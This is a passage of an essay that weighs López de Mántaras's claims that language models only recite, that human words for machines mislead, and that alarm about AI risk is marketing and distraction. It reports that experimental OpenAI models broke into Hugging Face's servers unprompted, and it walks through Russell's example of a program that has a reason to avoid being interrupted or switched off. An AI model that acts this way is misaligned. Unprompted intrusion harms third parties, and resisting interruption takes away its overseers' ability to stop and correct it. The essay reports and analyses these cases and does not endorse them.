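| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |

In base 9, for example, 27 + 15 is 43, because the units add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over. A person who understands carrying can work this out, if slowly. GPT-4 usually got such sums wrong, although it was almost perfect in base 10. This is good evidence that it relied heavily on procedures tied to the familiar versions of the tasks.

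The chess result is weaker evidence that GPT-4 only recited. If the model had applied its knowledge of ordinary chess to the variant, it would have scored about 12%, because every opening that is legal under one set of rules is illegal under the other. It scored about 50%, which looks more like confusion than recital. In base 9, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, without further training. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had little time, though not if they had plenty. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, while López de Mántaras used their chess result to argue that such models do not reason at all.

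The study is out of date because it tested a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Current models work through a problem at length before they answer. An agent can also write a short program that tracks each piece's position and checks every move, and the program works just as well with the pieces swapped.

### What success should count for

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of the idea that models only recite, because they have no known solution to recite. In 2026 AI systems found proofs that solved some of these problems. The Bankinter Innovation Foundation reports López de Mántaras as saying that AI systems cannot make discoveries on their own and can only extrapolate from patterns in earlier data. If finding these proofs counts as extrapolation, then so does much of what mathematicians do.

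He could fairly reply that a system can prove great theorems and still lack common sense. In the preface to his 2024 book, he wrote that AI had already managed things that seemed hard, such as chess and diagnosis, but could not yet do things that seemed easy, such as interpreting an everyday scene. A proof draws on expert knowledge and a computer can check it, but no computer can check whether someone has interpreted a social situation correctly. However, this reply defends only the claim that AI lacks common sense, which is narrower than the claim he made with the chess test, that language models do not reason.

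He cannot consistently count failures against understanding and ignore successes. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to reason or merely recite, and expects a reasoning model to pass a counterfactual test 90% of the time and a reciting model to pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it reasons drops from 50% to 12.5% (0.05 / 0.40). If it passes, the probability rises to 75% (0.45 / 0.60). These numbers are invented, but whenever failing a test would lower the probability that a model reasons, passing it must raise that probability. The rise may be small, especially if a model can pass without reasoning, but it cannot be zero.

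López de Mántaras seems to accept this in principle. In the book he rejects Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, because it rewards deception and covers only what can be put into words. He wants a set of tests covering the whole range of abilities that make up intelligence, above all common sense, which suggests that he would count passing them as some evidence of intelligence.

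None of this refutes the conceptual argument, because it doesn't depend on test scores. Searle's room would pass the chess test, explain Juan's evening and prove new theorems, and Searle would still say that it understood nothing. For the same reason, the argument is no basis for predicting that a machine will fail at a task. Yet López de Mántaras used it that way in 2020, when he wrote that machines capable of wide-ranging conversation were very distant without real understanding of language. Chatbots now hold such conversations, so either they understand something or conversation requires less understanding than he thought.

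## Human words for machines and the debate about AI risk

On 4 June 2026, López de Mántaras gave a lecture in Santiago de Compostela on the human words people use for AI. In its abstract, he argues that language models have amplified a centuries-old psychological habit, and he gives two early examples.

### The Mechanical Turk, ELIZA and an optical illusion

The Mechanical Turk was an eighteenth-century figure in Turkish dress, seated at a cabinet, that seemed to play chess by clockwork. A human player hid inside the cabinet and chose the moves. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. Some people confided in it even though they knew it was a program.

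ELIZA is a better example than the Turk. The Turk's spectators were right that something in the cabinet understood chess, but they mistook a hidden person for a machine. ELIZA contained only a short list of rules, so its users were responding to a mind that did not exist. Today's language models are harder to judge than either. They have no hidden operator, but the Othello experiment suggests that they contain much more than ELIZA did.

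López de Mántaras compares the impression that a chatbot understands to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line ending in arrow tails looks longer than an equal line ending in arrowheads, even after you measure both. The comparison describes well how the impression persists. It doesn't help show that the impression is false, because researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding as they can measure the length of a line.

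López de Mántaras argues that mistaking a program for a mind causes three harms: people misjudge situations, delegate decisions they should keep, and gradually stop trusting one another as convincing fake content and fake identities spread. He fears that this loss of trust will weaken journalism, the courts and democracy. The first two harms do follow from the mistake. A manager who believes that a program understands job applicants is more likely to let it reject them. But the loss of trust comes mostly from the fakes themselves. Someone who gets a phone call in a cloned copy of her son's voice believes she is talking to her son, and more careful words about machines would not protect her.

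### The three charges

On 18 September 2026, he spoke at a press briefing with Nuria Oliver, director of the research centre ELLIS Alicante, and Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago and had moderated the June lecture. SMC España said it organized the briefing in response to recent news. OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, a former employee of its rival Anthropic had warned that AI could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and several company leaders had called for slower development. In July, experimental OpenAI models had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to.

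López de Mántaras attributed the alarm about AI risk to marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*, which the website Tercera Información reprinted, gives his reasoning on each.

López de Mántaras argued that describing machines in human terms helps to market them. The more a machine seems to think, conspire or rebel, he said, the more extraordinary the company's technology looks to investors and customers. He had made a similar point in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, where he called OpenAI executives' talk of a new era of general AI a strategy for attracting venture capital.

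López de Mántaras argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. He listed discrimination by biased systems, exploitation of workers, mass surveillance, environmental damage and the loss of people's mental skills.

His third criticism is that portraying a machine as out of control shifts blame from engineers and executives to the algorithm, making the company look like a bystander to events for which it is legally responsible.

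### Barro's defence of "think"

Barro disagreed about the words, arguing that verbs such as "think" and "conspire" can be a useful shorthand for explaining complicated processes to the public, as long as nobody attributes consciousness or intentions to the system. López de Mántaras answered that speakers have to make it very clear that the language is metaphorical, or people get confused.

Their positions are therefore fairly close, since both accept the verbs under certain conditions. A warning can correct what people do even if, as López de Mántaras said in June, the illusion persists after they know about it. For example, a carpenter who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees unequal lines but cuts the boards to the same length.

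López de Mántaras doesn't always follow his own rule. He gave no such warning when he called machines "stupid" in 2020.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, share López de Mántaras's worries about misplaced trust and hidden responsibility, but they are much stricter about language. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they object to saying that a user "asked" a chatbot something, that it made a "mistake", or that "ChatGPT helps the students". They recall that the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about researchers who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. He advised them to name it G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. Bender and Inie want writers to describe what people use a system for, rather than what it is "good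 at".

The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these rules. "The AI went rogue" leaves OpenAI out. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" includes the company but wrongly implies that somebody there ordered the attack. "Models that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face's servers, and no employee had told them to" includes both OpenAI's role and the absence of an order, without implying anything about whether the models have minds. Journalists like the shorthand partly because it is shorter, but the extra words seem worth including for an incident like this one.

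### Do human words raise trust?

Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated greater competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems", "sophisticated statistical models" or even "machine learning". They also cite a 2025 article which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it and more likely to see it as magical. Both findings fit the charge that such language serves as marketing. Companies have a reason to prefer a grander name if the name alone raises expectations.

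His claims are stronger than either finding supports, though. People can believe that a system is competent without buying it or following its bad advice. The comparison of terms also concerns the established name of the field, which is part of the name of López de Mántaras's own institute, rather than verbs such as "conspire". People who know little about AI differ from experts in many other ways that could affect how willing they are to use it.

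*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a cautious review of the risks, notes that human-like framing can produce unwarranted trust, and that the design of the products matters as well as how users interpret them. The role of design limits what a change in vocabulary can achieve. Even if a newspaper stops writing that a chatbot "thinks", its readers will still use chatbots that call themselves "I".

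The marketing charge is weakest for warnings of extinction, because saying that a product may kill everyone is a strange way to sell it, even if it implies that the product is powerful. In a *New York Times* essay reprinted in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), a computer scientist at Georgetown University instead traces the alarm to the rationalists, a movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that regards uncontrolled superintelligent AI as the gravest threat to humanity. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor, and OpenAI's president reportedly led a weekly reading group on his texts. By contrast, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia and has few links to the movement, dismisses such talk as unhelpful science fiction.

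Huang's example counts against López de Mántaras's explanation of AI alarm as salesmanship. Nvidia profits when investors believe that AI is immensely powerful, so if alarm were mainly a sales technique, we would expect Huang to use it too. One executive doesn't settle the matter, and people can sincerely believe something that also helps them raise money. But the charge of salesmanship looks considerably stronger against announcements of general AI, like those about Astra, than against warnings of extinction.

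### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics were already calling warnings of AI catastrophe a distraction in 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. According to BusinessWorld, critics accused the institute of putting imagined apocalyptic scenarios ahead of more immediate concerns such as racist and sexist biases.

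Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They exposed participants to stories about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and measured their concern about different dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that the stories made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harms AI does now.

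This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings and a funding agency that pays for one project has to refuse another. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. Settling the question for institutions would require studying budgets, hearings and regulators' priorities over several years. The review adds that how much human-like language contributes to any such distraction still needs research. López de Mántaras could therefore be right that talk of extinction distracts governments but wrong that words like "conspire" cause the distraction.

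The two topics may not compete. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. As a hypothetical example, if automated falsehoods destroyed trust in health authorities, a country would handle the next dangerous pandemic worse. On this view, somebody who cares only about extinction still has reasons to reduce disinformation today.

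The pause letter is a poor example of distraction, because it asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda as well as whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. It also called for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content and for liability for harm caused by AI, measures that would help with the harms López de Mántaras worries about.

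The Hugging Face attack makes it even harder to separate present dangers from fears of losing control of AI. It harmed a real company, but it also involved models doing something nobody had asked for, which people with those fears have been predicting. According to SMC España, Oliver said at the briefing that these tools are already dangerous because such behaviour can appear in unforeseen and unpredictable ways.

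### Who answers for the machine

The charge about responsibility is partly about how executives talk. The Georgetown computer scientist agrees with it but rejects the marketing explanation. He writes that heads of AI companies react to incidents with their own products as if they were outside observers of an unstoppable force of nature. If Ford's cars started catching fire, he adds, nobody would let its chief executive change the subject to how unprepared society is for flying cars.

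In *Ni piensa ni conspira*, Arrilucea (2026) reported the panel's warning that the way people talk about AI can determine how much responsibility companies accept. This is plausible for public opinion, and such language may influence what legislators demand, but a court is harder to mislead. A program is not a legal person and has no money, so nobody can sue it, and a judge has to look for a human or a company however the company describes the program. Talk of a rebellious machine could still help a company argue that it could not have foreseen the damage. But alarm can also increase a company's legal exposure, because that argument is difficult to make after years of public warnings that its models might escape control.

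According to Agencia SINC, the three academics on the panel wanted people to call the recent attacks by language models "cybercrimes", and wanted developers to bear direct legal liability. But laws against breaking into computers generally require intent. If the models have no intentions, as López de Mántaras holds, and no employee intended the attack, it is unclear who committed the crime. Negligence fits his view better, because a court can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions without deciding whether the models intended anything. SMC España notes that the European Union's AI regulation does not explicitly mention agents, so legislators may have a gap to fill.

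### Warnings from people who sell no AI

Commercial motives can't explain why so many academics are worried. El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023) reported that two professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, headed the signatories of the pause letter. Carles Sierra, López de Mántaras's successor as director of the IIIA, signed it too. BusinessWorld reported that the main funder of the institute behind the letter was the foundation of Elon Musk, who has business interests in AI, but that hardly explains Sierra's signature.

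Bengio gave his reasons for signing the letter in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but the unexpected speed of progress had changed his mind. He thought the risk of disinformation was easier to predict than the risk of harm from autonomous systems with their own goals, and he wanted researchers to study both. He said the letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, a claim he called technically wrong. He also warned against setting aside harm to people alive today, because it is much more tangible than distant risks.

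None of this sounds like marketing or distraction. López de Mántaras could say that professors also gain attention and grants from dramatic warnings, but critics of hype get invited to lectures and briefings too, so it is better to look at the argument.

### Danger without understanding

In his 2020 article, López de Mántaras respectfully reported one such argument from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that if general AI ever arrives, it will be vital for machines to pursue people's real goals rather than inflexibly carry out clear but wrong instructions. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it would ask before acting and let people switch it off.

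An example with invented numbers illustrates why uncertainty helps. Suppose a program is deciding whether to delete old files. It assigns a 70% probability that the owner wants them gone, in which case deleting them would gain 10 points, and a 30% probability that they matter, in which case deleting them would lose 20.

- If it deletes them without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
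- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it asks, and the owner stops it whenever the files matter, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

So a program that maximizes expected value will ask, and will accept being stopped. Now suppose its designers have made it certain that the owner wants the files gone. Deleting them is worth 10, and asking is also worth 10, minus whatever the delay costs. The program has no reason to ask, and it has some reason to avoid interruption. If the designers were wrong, the files are lost. (The calculation also assumes that the owner knows which files matter, which won't always hold for harder decisions.)

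The program in this example only has to be good at pursuing a goal that somebody specified badly. It doesn't have to be conscious, hate anyone or understand what a file is, so "competence without comprehension" describes it fairly. Even if López de Mántaras is right that machines understand nothing, the danger Russell describes remains, and it could be worse. As López de Mántaras reports it, Russell's solution requires machines to learn to understand our desires and why we decide as we do, so it may fail if machines can't understand anything.

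His better reply is that a system without common sense would be too incompetent to threaten humanity. That is a forecast about capability, and his forecasts of what AI could do with language were too low. Barro was more careful at the briefing. He said there was no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk, but that AI had become capable and autonomous enough to justify concern about cybersecurity and the lack of a regulatory framework. Russell's argument is compatible with this, since it describes what could go wrong with a sufficiently capable machine without giving a date or a probability. López de Mántaras was more generous to Russell than to worries about AI risk in general. At the end of the same 2020 article, he left the fear of a superior AI to people who "confuse science with science fiction".

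### AlphaFold as the model to follow

At the briefing, López de Mántaras said that slowing down was not enough. He wants to redirect AI towards systems that are more specific, transparent, robust, controllable and useful, and gave the protein-folding system AlphaFold as his example. According to Agencia SINC, he called AlphaFold transparent, robust and useful, and the most impressive achievement of the last 10 or 15 years.

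López de Mántaras's complaint in a 2020 article that neural networks are black boxes applies to AlphaFold, a deep neural network, as much as to an image classifier. He wrote that often not even the designers know exactly why a network succeeds or fails, which makes its decisions practically impossible to explain. He added that listing the mathematical operations does not count as an explanation.

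AlphaFold is transparent in weaker senses. DeepMind has published the method, and the system gives a confidence estimate for each part of a predicted structure. Most importantly, a laboratory can check a prediction by determining the protein's structure experimentally, which is probably what matters most to a biologist. AlphaFold is also easy to control, because it outputs the positions of atoms and cannot send an email or break into a server. These are good reasons to like AlphaFold, but they come from its narrow task and the tests available for it, not from anyone being able to follow its reasoning.

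Specific AI is not necessarily safe either. The applications that alarmed López de Mántaras in 2020 were all specific AI: face recognition, programs that judges use in parole decisions to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and autonomous weapons. The summary printed with that article blamed the field's problems on its concentration on efficient machines for narrow and lucrative purposes. By 2026, when general-purpose chatbots and agents were earning the money, he was asking for more specific systems.

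Some people on the other side of the extinction debate support part of López de Mántaras's proposal. The pause letter asked developers to make existing systems more transparent, robust and interpretable, and Bengio wanted public money for systems dedicated to health research and climate change, which he thought much less open to misuse than generalist ones. The practical obstacle is money, and Barro told the briefing that academic research had lost touch with the most advanced AI because governments had neglected to invest in it. AlphaFold, López de Mántaras's best example of the AI he wants, was built by DeepMind, which belongs to Google, one of the large companies he criticizes.
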